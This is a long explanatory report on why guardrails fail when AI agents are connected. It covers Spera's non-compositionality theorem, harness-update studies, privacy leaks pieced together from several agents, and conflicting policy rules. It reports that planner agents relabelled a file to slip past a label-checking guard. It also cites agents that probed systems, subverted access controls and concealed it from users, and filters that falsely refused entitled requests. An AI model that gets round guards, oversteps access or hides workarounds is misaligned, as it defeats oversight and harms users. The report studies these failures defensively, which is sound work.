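| Detailed prompt with the original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the editable label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the label's origin | 0 | 95.6% |

All 22 violations under the label-checking guard occurred in the 96 runs where an ordinary change could alter the label. In one typical run, the planner found that the policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta, although nobody had instructed it to look for a loophole. The guard worked as designed, but it relied on a label that the planner could change.

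The origin-checking guard blocked at least one prohibited action in 51 runs, and the planner still completed the task safely in 44 of them. After a block, the planner kept control and could choose another route. This suggests that agents can often finish their tasks under strict checks, but the experiment provided legitimate alternatives that a real workflow may lack.

The two zeros in the table have different explanations. With the detailed prompt, the planners never attempted a prohibited transfer, so the result depended on their behaviour. With the origin-checking guard, they attempted such transfers and the guard stopped them. That second zero was also nearly guaranteed, because the guard applied the same original rule that the experimenters used to count violations.

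Abdullah X deliberately built the flaw into the label-checking guard, so the experiment shows whether models will use such a flaw, but not how often real guardrails have one. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none. All four models are old, and three are small. A stronger model wasn't necessarily safer. In a separate set of high-conflict scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule in 25% of its runs with the label-checking guard.

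The setting was also synthetic, with at most six actions per run, and only the planner was a live model. Once the planner delegated to a suitable specialist, the software marked the task complete. The planners knew which record their guard checked, and only those with the origin-checking guard learned that ordinary changes leave the restriction in place. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a guard's design from that of the planner's knowledge.

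If the records agent in the example can mark a summary "cleared for sending", the mail agent's guardrail should accept that mark only after finding the event that cleared the summary, such as an employee's approval, in a record that no agent can edit.

### Missing context

A receiving agent may have the right permissions and still lack the context its guardrail needs. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport and the fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A guardrail that reserves business class for executives would not stop this booking if it got the traveller's rank from the booking agent.

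Reid and colleagues recommend a form with fixed fields instead of free text. The booking agent then sees that the airport and fare class are empty, and asks for them. They cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, including cases where agents withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. But a form helps only with the fields its designer included, and an agent's guardrail may need different information than the agent needs for its job.

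The mail agent, for instance, needs only a recipient and a text to send an email, but its guardrail also needs the address Ana originally gave. If the front agent writes only "send it to her accountant", the records agent may fill in an old address from her file. The guardrail then compares the old address in the tool call with the same old address in the handoff and finds a match. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls such an action "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization".

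The company also cannot assume from separate tests that the receiving agent's model will notice the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* that an agent can behave differently inside a pipeline than its responses to direct requests would suggest.

Passing the whole conversation to every agent would supply the missing context but also spread Ana's personal information to agents that don't need it. Reid and colleagues advise giving agents only the information they may pass on. To preserve the context without spreading Ana's information, the company can store her original request where no agent can edit it and attach a reference number to the task. The mail agent's guardrail uses the number to look up the address she gave, without showing the conversation to the mail agent's model. If the guardrail finds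 no address, it holds the email until Ana confirms one.

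## Settings that are safe separately and unsafe together

Agents can have the right permissions and all the context they need and still do harm through a series of permitted actions. Reading a customer's record is harmless if the record stays inside the company, and sending email is harmless if the email contains nothing private. An agent that can do only one of these can't disclose a record to an outsider, but two agents that can do one each and pass data to each other may be able to, even if each team tested its own agent and found nothing wrong. Each guardrail allows its own agent's step, so the guardrails don't contradict each other.

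### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that separate checks cannot rule this out. In Spera's model, a capability is something a system can do, such as query a database or write text. A rule has a set of preconditions, *S*, and a set of effects, *T*. It fires only when the system has every capability in *S*, and it then gives the system every capability in *T*. The system never loses a capability.

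The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything reachable from *A*. To find it, start with *A*, add the effects of every rule whose preconditions are all present, and repeat until nothing changes:

*C₀ = A*

*Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {the effects T of every rule (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ}*

Let *F* be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*. The theorem is that two sets *A* and *B* can each be safe while their union, *A ∪ B*, is not.

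One example proves it. Let *r* be reading a record, *s* sending a message outside the company, and *d* disclosing the record. The only rule is {*r*, *s*} → {*d*}, and *d* is forbidden. Then:

- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, which is safe
- cl({*s*}) = {*s*}, which is safe
- cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *d*}, which is unsafe

The example is as small as possible, with three capabilities and one rule that has two preconditions. If every rule had a single precondition, anything reachable from the union would already be reachable from *A* or from *B*, so the union of two safe sets would always be safe.

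### Computing the closure

This version is too coarse for the company with the front, records and mail agents, which must read records and send email to answer customers. If *d* meant any customer data leaving the company, Ana's accountant could never receive her summary. So let *d* mean that customer data reaches someone who isn't entitled to it, and let *s* be the ability to email any outside address without approval. To describe the route between the agents, let *h* mean that the records agent can hand data to the mail agent, and *c* that the mail agent holds customer data. The rules are {*r*, *h*} → {*c*} and {*c*, *s*} → {*d*}.

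Spera's algorithm tracks how many preconditions each rule is still missing. It takes one capability at a time from a waiting list and lowers the count for every rule that needs it. When a rule's count reaches zero, the rule fires, and the algorithm adds any new effects to the list.

| Capability taken from the list | Missing for {*r*, *h*} → {*c*} | Missing for {*c*, *s*} → {*d*} | Added to the list |
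|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | *r*, *h*, *s* |
| *r* | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| *h* | 0 | 2 | *c* |
| *s* | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | *d* |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | Nothing, so the algorithm stops |

Guardrails affect the calculation by limiting an agent's capabilities. If the mail team requires human approval for every new address, its agent no longer has *s* and the closure no longer contains *d*, but the company can still email Ana's accountant.

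With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* preconditions per rule, the number of steps grows in proportion to *n + mk*, because each capability joins the list at most once and each rule's counter goes down at most *k* times. For 200 capabilities and 1,000 rules with up to four preconditions each, that is about 4,200 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

Some capabilities can be produced only by a rule with several preconditions. Spera also proves that deciding whether a set yields any such capability is P-complete, which means the problem can be solved in a reasonable time, but dividing it among many processors probably wouldn't make it much faster.

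Other results concern minimal unsafe sets, such as {*r*, *h*, *s*}, which become safe if any one capability is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, so a company could list these sets once and check every new group against the list. According to Spera, even deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. This can't be right unless every coNP-complete problem has a fast solution, because it is enough to compute the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each capability left out in turn, which takes four runs for {*r*, *h*, *s*}. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still be hard, because there may be exponentially many.

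Another theorem fails on the paper's own three-capability example. It states that capabilities have diminishing returns, so a new one adds less to a larger set. But adding *r* or *s* alone to an empty set yields one capability, while adding both yields three. Spera derives a guarantee for choosing capabilities one by one from this theorem, so that guarantee fails too. Neither error affects the main theorem or the closure algorithm.

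### How much follows from the theorem

Even if each agent is safe on its own, a company can't conclude that the group is safe. One counterexample is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show how often combinations go wrong. Most combinations of harmless capabilities may well be harmless.

Spera's data don't settle this either. Of 900 recorded tool-use runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several things at once. This figure counts dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it doesn't measure safety incidents. Most steps with such dependencies are probably harmless. In Spera's travel example, an agent can offer a discounted package only after it has a flight, a hotel and an insurance quote.

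Spera also concedes that the mathematics is old. The same pattern occurs in logic programming and in Petri nets, which model processes that run side by side, and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions. Spera mainly adds the application to agents and a fast calculation that can replace separate checks.

That calculation is cautious in one respect, because it applies a rule whenever the rule's preconditions exist, whether or not the agents would ever act on them. So an unsafe verdict means the harm is possible, and a company still has to judge how likely it is.

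### Joining systems that are each secure

Computer scientists met a similar problem when organisations began linking their networks. *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* (Gong and Qian, 1993) describes a corporation that buys a research organisation. Alice, in the research organisation, supervises Bob and may read his files, but he may not read hers. Diana, in the corporation, is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and may read his files. After the purchase, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. But if someone also gives Bob access to Diana's file cabinet, Bob can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles.

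Each permission in this example is a simple link from one person to another, and no rule has two preconditions. The failure comes from the links that the merger added. Spera's model keeps the list of rules fixed, so simple links can't cause a failure there. A company that connects its agents usually pools their capabilities and creates new routes between them at the same time.

Gong and Qian set two conditions for connecting systems securely. Any access permitted within one of the original systems must remain permitted, and any access forbidden there must remain forbidden, even by an indirect path. This is fairly easy to check, because a program can work out who can reach whom in the combined system and compare the result with the original permissions. The time this takes grows at most with the cube of the number of users.

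Repairing a violation is harder. Removing every new link always works but defeats the purpose of adding them. Finding the largest set of links that is still secure is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A faster method adds the links one at a time and skips any that would cause a violation. The result is secure, and putting back any skipped link would make it insecure, but a different order might have kept more links.

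The shape of the network matters too. If it is a tree (a network without loops), such as several systems connected only to a central one, the whole network is secure when each connection is secure. A ring can be insecure even when each connection is secure, because access can travel all the way round and come back to a system at a point where that system forbids it.

A manager agent may be safe when paired with either of two specialists and unsafe with both, for example if one specialist can read records and the other can send email. The manager and its specialists form a star, but Gong and Qian proved their safety result for stars only for access that passes along a chain. The result doesn't carry over to rules with several preconditions.

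Gong and Qian also suggest that when two links are unsafe together, the software should allow whichever is used first and then block the other. In the customer-service example, a task could no longer email unapproved addresses once the records agent had read a record, but a task that only sends a newsletter still could.

### Checking the union or stating assumptions

A company that governs all its agents can restore a safety guarantee by computing the closure of their capabilities, which is everything they can do together, given the routes between them. If the closure contains no forbidden capability, the group is safe under the listed rules. Both this computation and an audit of the joint configuration require someone who knows every agent's capabilities. When the group includes opaque agents from other organisations, possibly nobody has that knowledge.

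The alternative is assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, give the simplest rule for two components, *M₁* and *M₂*:

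1. Whenever assumption *A* holds, *M₁* satisfies property *P*.
2. *M₂* satisfies *A* in any surroundings.
3. Therefore *M₁* and *M₂* together satisfy *P*.

Suppose *P* is that no full account number leaves the company by email, and *A* is that the records agent masks every number it hands over. The mail team must show that its agent never sends a full number if the records agent gives it only masked ones, and that it has no other source of account numbers. The records team must show that its agent always masks the numbers. The teams only have to agree on *A*, so neither needs to see the other's settings.

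The words "in any surroundings" matter because the records agent built with OpenAI's SDK stopped masking once another agent came after it in the chain, so it didn't satisfy *A*.

The rule also excludes circular promises. For example, the records agent might mask numbers only if the mail agent has labelled the recipient as external, while the mail agent adds the label only if the summary is already masked. Each team can truthfully promise that its agent will act once the other has, yet neither agent ever does. Some circular arguments are valid under stricter conditions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves one for agents that learn by trial and error, provided that they start in a certified state and choose only jointly permitted actions. The proof requires an explicit model of the states the agents can reach, which would be hard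 to write for agents that exchange free text.

Good assumptions are hard to find. *A* must be strong enough for the mail team to prove its part, but not so strong that it excludes safe partners. For a component with a finite number of states, an algorithm can construct the weakest sufficient assumption, which holds in exactly the environments where *P* holds. Otherwise, people usually have to write the assumption themselves, which Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu call "highly non-trivial".

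Someone also has to check the assumption while the agents run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a contract that requires an agent to keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service provides valid authorisation information. If that assumption is false, the contract counts as satisfied at the end of the run. An agent that overpaid because the service sent it invalid information would therefore have met its contract, even though the company lost money.

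Researchers can rarely guarantee a language-model agent's behavior with certainty, so some attach probabilities to the guarantees. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks in which each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds in 99% of runs, all three hold in at least 97%, because at most 3% of runs can include a failure. The three layers protect a single agent, and Bensalem and colleagues list the extension to several agents as an open problem.

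Agents' failures are not always independent, so companies that assume they are may get too favorable a figure. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested for independence in 18,000 two-agent tasks. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor choice for catching the first one's mistakes.

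### When the list of rules is incomplete

All these guarantees depend on an accurate description of what the agents can do. Suppose the company lists email as the only way for data to leave, but the mail agent can also write to a shared calendar that outside partners can read. Even a correctly computed closure then won't contain *d*.

Adding a rule can enlarge a closure but never shrink it, so discovering more rules can overturn a safe verdict but not an unsafe one. Updating the result takes little work. If at least one precondition of the new rule is unreachable, the closure stays the same. Otherwise, the company runs the algorithm again.

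Finding the missing rules is harder. Spera extracts rules from records of past runs, but those records won't include a dangerous combination that hasn't happened yet. The description can also be wrong about what it does include. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment recorded as within budget, even though the service may have charged extra fees. A proof that an agent stays within its budget covers only the recorded amounts, so the company needs other evidence that the records match the bill.

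### Updates that are safe until they meet

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, measured how often harness changes that are acceptable separately are unsafe together. A harness is the software around a model, including its memory, prompts, reusable skills and tools, and some agents now update their own from experience. The study combined components of one agent, not several agents.

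In one paper's introductory example, one update changes the prompt to add Bob to an authorised group, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. A rule lets the authorised group use any stored account. The prompt update alone gives Bob no access because no account is stored, and the memory update alone gives him none because he isn't authorised. Together, the two updates let him use the account.

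Zhang and colleagues ran each request in four versions of the harness: with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. A case was eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three versions and could still do its task with each update alone. An eligible case counted as a failure if the agent violated the safety criterion with both updates. They also checked the record of the run for evidence that the combination caused the violation. The model was Qwen3-32B, and there was no attacker.

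| Benchmark | Cases run | Eligible cases | Failures with both updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

Zhang and colleagues found 18 failures that testing pairs of updates did not catch, because the agent behaved safely with every single update and every pair but failed when three were combined. Fifteen of these failures were among 138 eligible cases on AgentDojo, and three were among 578 on Agent Security Bench.

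The percentages are not estimates of how often this happens in practice, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim they are. The 600 AgentDojo cases come from 60 variants of one banking task and only 11 updates, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures may be largely the same failure repeated. Agent-SafetyBench had too few eligible cases for its rate to mean much. Agent Security Bench covered ten kinds of work, from law to system administration, so its 1.5% has a broader basis, but the researchers again picked tools that could have serious consequences.

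Checking every combination in advance soon becomes impractical because, with three kinds of component, the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of stored items. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that keeps a list of combinations that might matter. When an update arrives, the software proposes combinations with related items, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. The monitor tracks which items are in use while the agent works. Once every item in a listed combination is in use, the monitor calls a safety checker before the next action takes effect.

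| Benchmark | Failures left with the monitor | Failures left when checking every action | Share of actions the monitor checked | Added time per task, monitor and full checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 of 157 | 1 of 157 | 33.6% | 32.5 and 103.9 seconds |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 20.1% | 28.1 and 139.5 seconds |
| Agent Security Bench | 1 of 1,243 | 0 of 1,243 | 24.6% | 19.8 and 80.5 seconds |

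The monitor found most of the moments that needed a check, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as it did under full checking. But the checker applied the same safety criterion that the benchmark used to count failures. A company has no predefined criterion that identifies every failure, so its own checker would probably miss more. Twenty to thirty seconds per task is also a long delay for a customer waiting for a reply.

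For several agents with different owners, the monitor would have to track which prompts, memories and tools are active in each one. Zhang and colleagues could see all of these because they belonged to one harness.

### Private facts pieced together from several agents

Agents can also disclose private information when their answers to separate questions are combined. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, describes this kind of disclosure as the outcome that step-by-step controls address least.

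*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that a limit on what each agent reveals about its own sensitive data doesn't impose the same limit on what a chain of agents reveals. For example, if one agent reveals a random string of digits and another reveals a password scrambled with that string, neither answer alone contains any information about the password, but someone with both can work it out.

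Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether someone could infer private information by combining answers from several agents. In one example, separate agents hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Someone who questions all of them can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart. No single agent has all this information, and each answer looks harmless by itself.

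The experiment used 119 scenarios with invented data. They included both private and harmless conclusions, all of which required answers from several agents. An attacking agent, running on Qwen3-32B, questioned the others one at a time. For each defence, the table gives the percentage of attacks that failed to reveal the private fact and the percentage of harmless enquiries that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
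|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List of sensitive combinations, plus earlier queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Sharing histories and voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning only, Qwen's two figures add up to 100%, and so do Gemini's. The attacker got its answer about as often as the harmless questioner, so these agents apparently did not usefully distinguish between the two. GPT-5 did better from the start, and the list and earlier queries were enough to raise its figure to 92.1%.

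When the agents shared histories, they saw one another's queries and answers but not the underlying data, and any one of them could veto a reply. This protected privacy and interfered less with harmless enquiries than estimating the questioner's intentions did. Two other comparisons weaken the case for sharing, though. Patil and colleagues also had a single agent vote several times without seeing the others' histories. With Qwen, the average of the two percentages was 78.7% for this method and 78.4% for sharing, although sharing did better with the other two models. With GPT-5, the list and earlier queries scored slightly higher than sharing.

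The attacker received a correct plan for combining the answers, so the leaks are close to the worst case for an attacker of that ability. All three models are old, and newer models may recognise more of these combinations. Even so, about a third of harmless enquiries failed with most of the defences, and many failed without any special defence.

This kind of leak can happen without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes a single agent that uses several tools to carry out an ordinary request and combines their results into a sensitive conclusion about the user that the task didn't require. A front agent that collects results from several specialists can do the same, and an output guardrail that looks only for account numbers or medical records won't flag the conclusion as private.

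## Rules that contradict each other

Guardrails can also fail because their rules contradict each other. One rule may allow an event that another blocks, or forbid an action that another requires. Two owners may also use the same word for different things, which can hide a contradiction or make compatible rules seem to conflict.

### Different verdicts on the same event

Gaire and colleagues describe a company that doesn't let customer data leave the European Union. Its support agent runs on a model whose provider forbids revealing personal information unless necessary. When a customer asks what address is on their account, the agent fetches it from a European database, as the company's policy allows. A filter then masks the address or refuses to show it because it is personal information. Both rules are reasonable, but the customer is entitled to the address, so this is a false refusal.

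In a variant of the example, the model's rule is weaker and the customer gets the address. But the company's software logs the reply in an analytics system that copies its data to servers in the United States. The company has broken its own policy because whoever set up the logging did not consider it.

Gaire and colleagues advise companies to decide which layer's decision is final. They suggest that a later check, such as an email security filter, should still be able to overrule the model even if the model is supposed to have cleaned the text already. This helps catch problems the model misses, but it would not help the customer who wants the address, because the filter already comes after the database lookup and its refusal would stand. They also advise logging which policy caused each refusal, which would at least show the company which policy to examine.

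Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, a system that updates a guardrail's rules from feedback, define this kind of conflict exactly. Each rule *r* has a condition and a decision *d(r)*, which is either to allow or to refuse. Its scope is the set of events that meet the condition. Two rules *r* and *r′* conflict if

*d(r) ≠ d(r′)* and *Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅*

Two rules contradict each other if they lead to opposite decisions on at least one event. One of the paper's rules blocks sending confidential data to an external recipient. If another rule allowed any email that a customer had requested, the two would conflict over the summary for Ana's accountant. Limiting the first rule to emails that no customer had requested would remove the conflict.

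VEPA describes each event with fixed fields, such as the action, data, recipient and authorisation, whose values come from a finite list. Software can therefore test whether two rules' conditions overlap before either rule takes effect. It can't do this directly for rules in ordinary prose, because their scope depends on how a model interprets them each time. VEPA's guarantee is also limited, because a language model fills in the fields when an event contains free text. If the model labels the accountant as internal, the refusal won't apply.

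The account-number rules show a gap in the definition. Suppose the records team's rule refuses any message that contains a full account number, and the mail team's rule refuses any message that lacks one. The rules don't conflict under this definition, because both refuse and no message falls within the scope of both, but together they block every message. A company therefore also needs to check that each legitimate task has at least one version that passes all the rules.

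### Four ways to combine verdicts

Software engineers met this problem in access control, which determines who may do what with data and systems. XACML, a language for writing access rules, dates from February 2003. The standards body OASIS designed it for large enterprises in which the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments may each manage part of the security policy. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) gives the example of personal information, where the person concerned sets some of the disclosure rules and the company holding the information sets others. A combining algorithm turns the results of these rules into one decision.

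The standard algorithms include deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable. Under deny-overrides, a request is denied if any rule denies it, even if other rules permit it. Permit-overrides does the opposite. First-applicable uses the first rule in the list that applies to the request. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that no longer ties the language to the XML file format, keeps all three. Users may also define their own algorithm, so a company could rank the configuration owners and follow the highest-ranked owner whose rule applies.

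To compare the methods, suppose each team's rule also allows whatever it doesn't block. The records team's rule then allows a summary with a masked number, and the mail team's rule allows one with a full number.

| Method | Summary with full number | Summary with masked number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial wins | Block | Block | The company can't send any summary |
| A permission wins | Allow | Allow | Neither team's protection works |
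| First applicable rule wins, records agent first | Block | Allow | Only masked summaries go out |
| First applicable rule wins, mail agent first | Allow | Block | Only full numbers go out |
| Ranked owner wins, records team higher | Block | Allow | Only masked summaries go out |
| Ranked owner wins, mail team higher | Allow | Block | Only full numbers go out |

If nobody chooses a method, the company usually gets the first one, because each guardrail can stop the email by itself and so the email has to pass them all. To use any other method, the company has to combine the verdicts in one place before blocking anything.

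When permissions win, one team can cancel another team's block without knowing it exists. Adding another team's rules can then only loosen the joint configuration. The method also can't restore information that an earlier step has removed. If the lookup tool has already masked the number, the summary goes out masked despite a permission to send the full number.

Under first-applicable, the result depends on the order of the rules, which may have nothing to do with safety. If the software lists the rules in the order in which the agents work, a developer who rearranges the workflow can, without editing any rule, change which account numbers leave the company.

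A ranking of owners avoids this, because it stays the same when the agents change places. But someone with authority over both teams has to set it, and there may be no such person if the teams belong to separate companies. One ranking may also be too crude, because the records team probably knows best which data is allowed to leave the company, while the mail team may know best which recipients are safe.

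XACML also has an algorithm called only-one-applicable, which works on whole policies instead of single rules. If more than one policy applies, the result is "Indeterminate". This exposes the conflict but leaves the response to the enforcing software.

All these methods choose between existing verdicts, and none can produce a better message. For example, a separate reference number could identify the account without revealing the account number. The company can use a reference number only if the mail team rewrites its rule to accept one.

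### Duties that another rule forbids

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey of how AI applications enforce policies, gives an example in which applying the strictest verdict could be dangerous. One policy bars an agent from sending emails, and another requires it to message an emergency contact in a self-harm emergency. If email is the only way to reach the contact, the strictest verdict stops the agent from sending the required call for help.

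Guardrails check the actions that agents attempt, so they may miss a duty that an agent breaks by not acting. Suppose one rule bans an agent from sending email and another requires it to email a message in an emergency. If the agent knows about the ban and never tries to send the message, no guardrail runs and the log shows no violation. Letting permissions override bans would allow the emergency message, but it would also allow every other email that some rule permits.

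Hospitals handle such cases with "break-the-glass" rules, which suspend a normal restriction in specific circumstances. For example, an emergency-room doctor may open the chart of a patient she is treating, even if she isn't the patient's primary physician, because denying her access could be fatal. A similar exception might let an agent send one message with fixed wording to a contact the user has registered. Such exceptions work only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

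An agent can also have a duty it lacks the permissions to carry out, a problem Baracaldo traces to earlier research on access control. Suppose the company requires the records agent to notify customers whenever someone reads their record. The records agent can't send email, so it asks the mail agent, whose guardrail rejects the notice because the notice lacks a full account number. The records team can't fix this by changing its own settings, because the rule blocking the notice is in the mail team's settings.

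### How a conflict becomes a loop

A rejection need not end a task. If the software lets an agent continue after a blocked tool call, the agent may try to fix the problem, and two contradictory rules can keep it busy indefinitely:

1. The mail agent tries to send a masked summary, and the sending tool rejects it because it lacks a full account number.
2. The mail agent asks the records agent for the full number.
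3. The records agent repeats the lookup, and the lookup tool masks the number again.
4. The mail agent tries to send the new summary, and the sending tool rejects it again.

A retry limit helps less if each agent has its own. If the mail agent may try three times and the front agent may start the whole task three times, one request can lead to nine lookups and nine rejected emails. Gaire and colleagues list runaway loops and repeated tool calls among the hazards of connected agents because both consume resources and reduce human oversight.

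The agent might also look for a way around the obstacle. Baracaldo cites a study by Jha and colleagues (2026) in which agents ran into simulated errors such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs, the agents did something dangerous, such as probing systems without authorisation or subverting access controls. In over half of these cases, they never told the user. The errors were not rejections by guardrails, so the rate may differ when a guardrail blocks an agent. Still, a mail agent that can't get a full number from the records agent might search old emails for it.

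Baracaldo calls for standard error codes for policy violations, similar to the 404 code for a missing web page. These would help an agent tell a violation from a temporary fault, so it could retry only after a fault. The company could also keep one retry count for the whole task and pass the task to a person once the same rule has blocked it twice.

### Rules about which rule prevails

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a richer policy language for agents. "Deontic" refers to what someone may, must or must not do. The language has permissions, prohibitions, duties and waivers that release an agent from a duty. It also has priority rules, each giving one named rule precedence over another.

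The AgenticRei prototype intercepts each tool call and each message between agents. It reduces the event to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects, then looks for matching rules. The language model has no part in the decision. AgenticRei denies the action if no rule permits it, or if the check crashes or times out.

In one example, an organisation forbids the export of any regulated dataset, but a second rule permits it if the agent has a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. A priority rule puts the permission above the prohibition. If the agent has no credential, only the prohibition applies, so it can't export the data. The same happens if the credential comes from an unknown issuer, because the software discards it. If the credential comes from the named authority, both rules apply and the priority rule allows the export.

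In a second example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment by itself, but a treasury officer's approval triggers a permission that overrides this rule. The permission carries a duty to report the payment to the US financial authorities within 15 days, and a waiver removes the duty if the other party is legally exempt. AgenticRei adds the duty to the result it gives the agent, tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it, but it can't make the agent file the report.

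According to Joshi and colleagues, existing policy engines settle conflicts more crudely: a prohibition always wins in Cedar, the loading order decides in Open Policy Agent, and XACML applies one algorithm to a whole set of policies. Baracaldo instead describes Open Policy Agent as letting either denials or permissions win explicitly. Joshi and colleagues also state that simpler engines can't express the export policy. That seems too strong, because a company could write the exception into the prohibition itself by forbidding only exports without the right credential. Separate priority rules are more useful when the prohibition and the exception have different owners, since neither owner has to edit the other's rule and a higher authority can control the priority.

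For the account summary, a priority rule could put the records team's ban above the mail team's requirement, so that summaries go out masked. The requirement could still apply to messages the ban doesn't cover. Ranking individual rules is more precise than ranking the teams, but a person still has to notice the conflict and decide which rule takes priority.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that AgenticRei can't yet check a set of rules for conflicts in advance. Their payments example shows why such a check would be useful. The policy denies everything it doesn't explicitly permit, and it includes a duty to file the report but no permission to do so. Unless another policy grants that permission, or the engine treats every duty as a permission, AgenticRei would block the agent from filing the report.

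AgenticRei is also at an early stage. A decision took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements, but the prototype only simulates credential checks, and Joshi and colleagues argue for it with examples instead of testing it on working agents. They concede that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, which few teams have.

### The same word with two meanings

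Suppose both teams adopt the rule "Do not send confidential data to external recipients." The records team counts everyone outside the company as external. The mail team doesn't count people the customer has chosen, because they act for the customer. The same rule therefore forbids the email to Ana's accountant under the records team's definition but not under the mail team's.

Two rules can also seem to conflict when they don't. If the records team's ban covered bank account numbers and the mail team wanted the customer's account number with the company, the rules would not conflict. The teams should therefore compare definitions before they argue about whose rule prevails.

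Joshi and colleagues propose a shared hierarchy of terms. For example, a rule might forbid agents to read protected health information, and the hierarchy might list treatment plans and genetic test results as kinds of it. The rule then covers both, along with any kind added later. The hierarchy removes the ambiguity only if all the owners accept it. Whoever maintains it can also change the effect of many teams' rules at once by adding an entry.

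Definitions are harder to enforce when a model interprets the rules. Some guardrail systems, including *MAS-Guard* (2026), let owners describe allowed and prohibited topics in ordinary language. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well 10 leading general models and 5 specialised guardrail models apply policies given to them as text. The models were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy introduced its own concepts. Checking each rule separately improved the results. This may help a model understand each team's definition, but the company still needs a way to combine the verdicts.

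### IBM's tools for finding conflicts

In August 2026, IBM released a tool that looks for conflicts between policies written by different people. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format in which lawyers and engineers can write rules for a model's replies. For each risk, the format lists what a reply can't contain, what it may contain and what kind of reply the model should give, such as a refusal or a polite redirection.

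The tool first estimates whether two policies cover the same topic, related topics or different ones, and lists the keywords they share. It then reports three kinds of difference:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permission conflict | One policy allows content that the other forbids; the tool rates this as high severity |
| Response type conflict | The policies cover the same topic but call for different kinds of reply, such as information and refusal |
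| Unique risk | Only one of the policies covers the risk |

A unique risk isn't a contradiction, but it may point to a coverage gap.

Two of IBM's sample policies show why people have to review the findings. One is for places where adults may drink alcohol. If a minor asks how to get beer, the model must refuse, but it may mention the legal drinking age. The other, for places where alcohol is prohibited, calls for a polite redirection and forbids any information about alcoholic beverages. Comparing the texts could well produce both a permission conflict and a response type conflict, but the policies would never apply to the same request because they are for different places. VEPA's definition requires an event within the scope of both rules, but the format of the policies records the place only in a free-text description.

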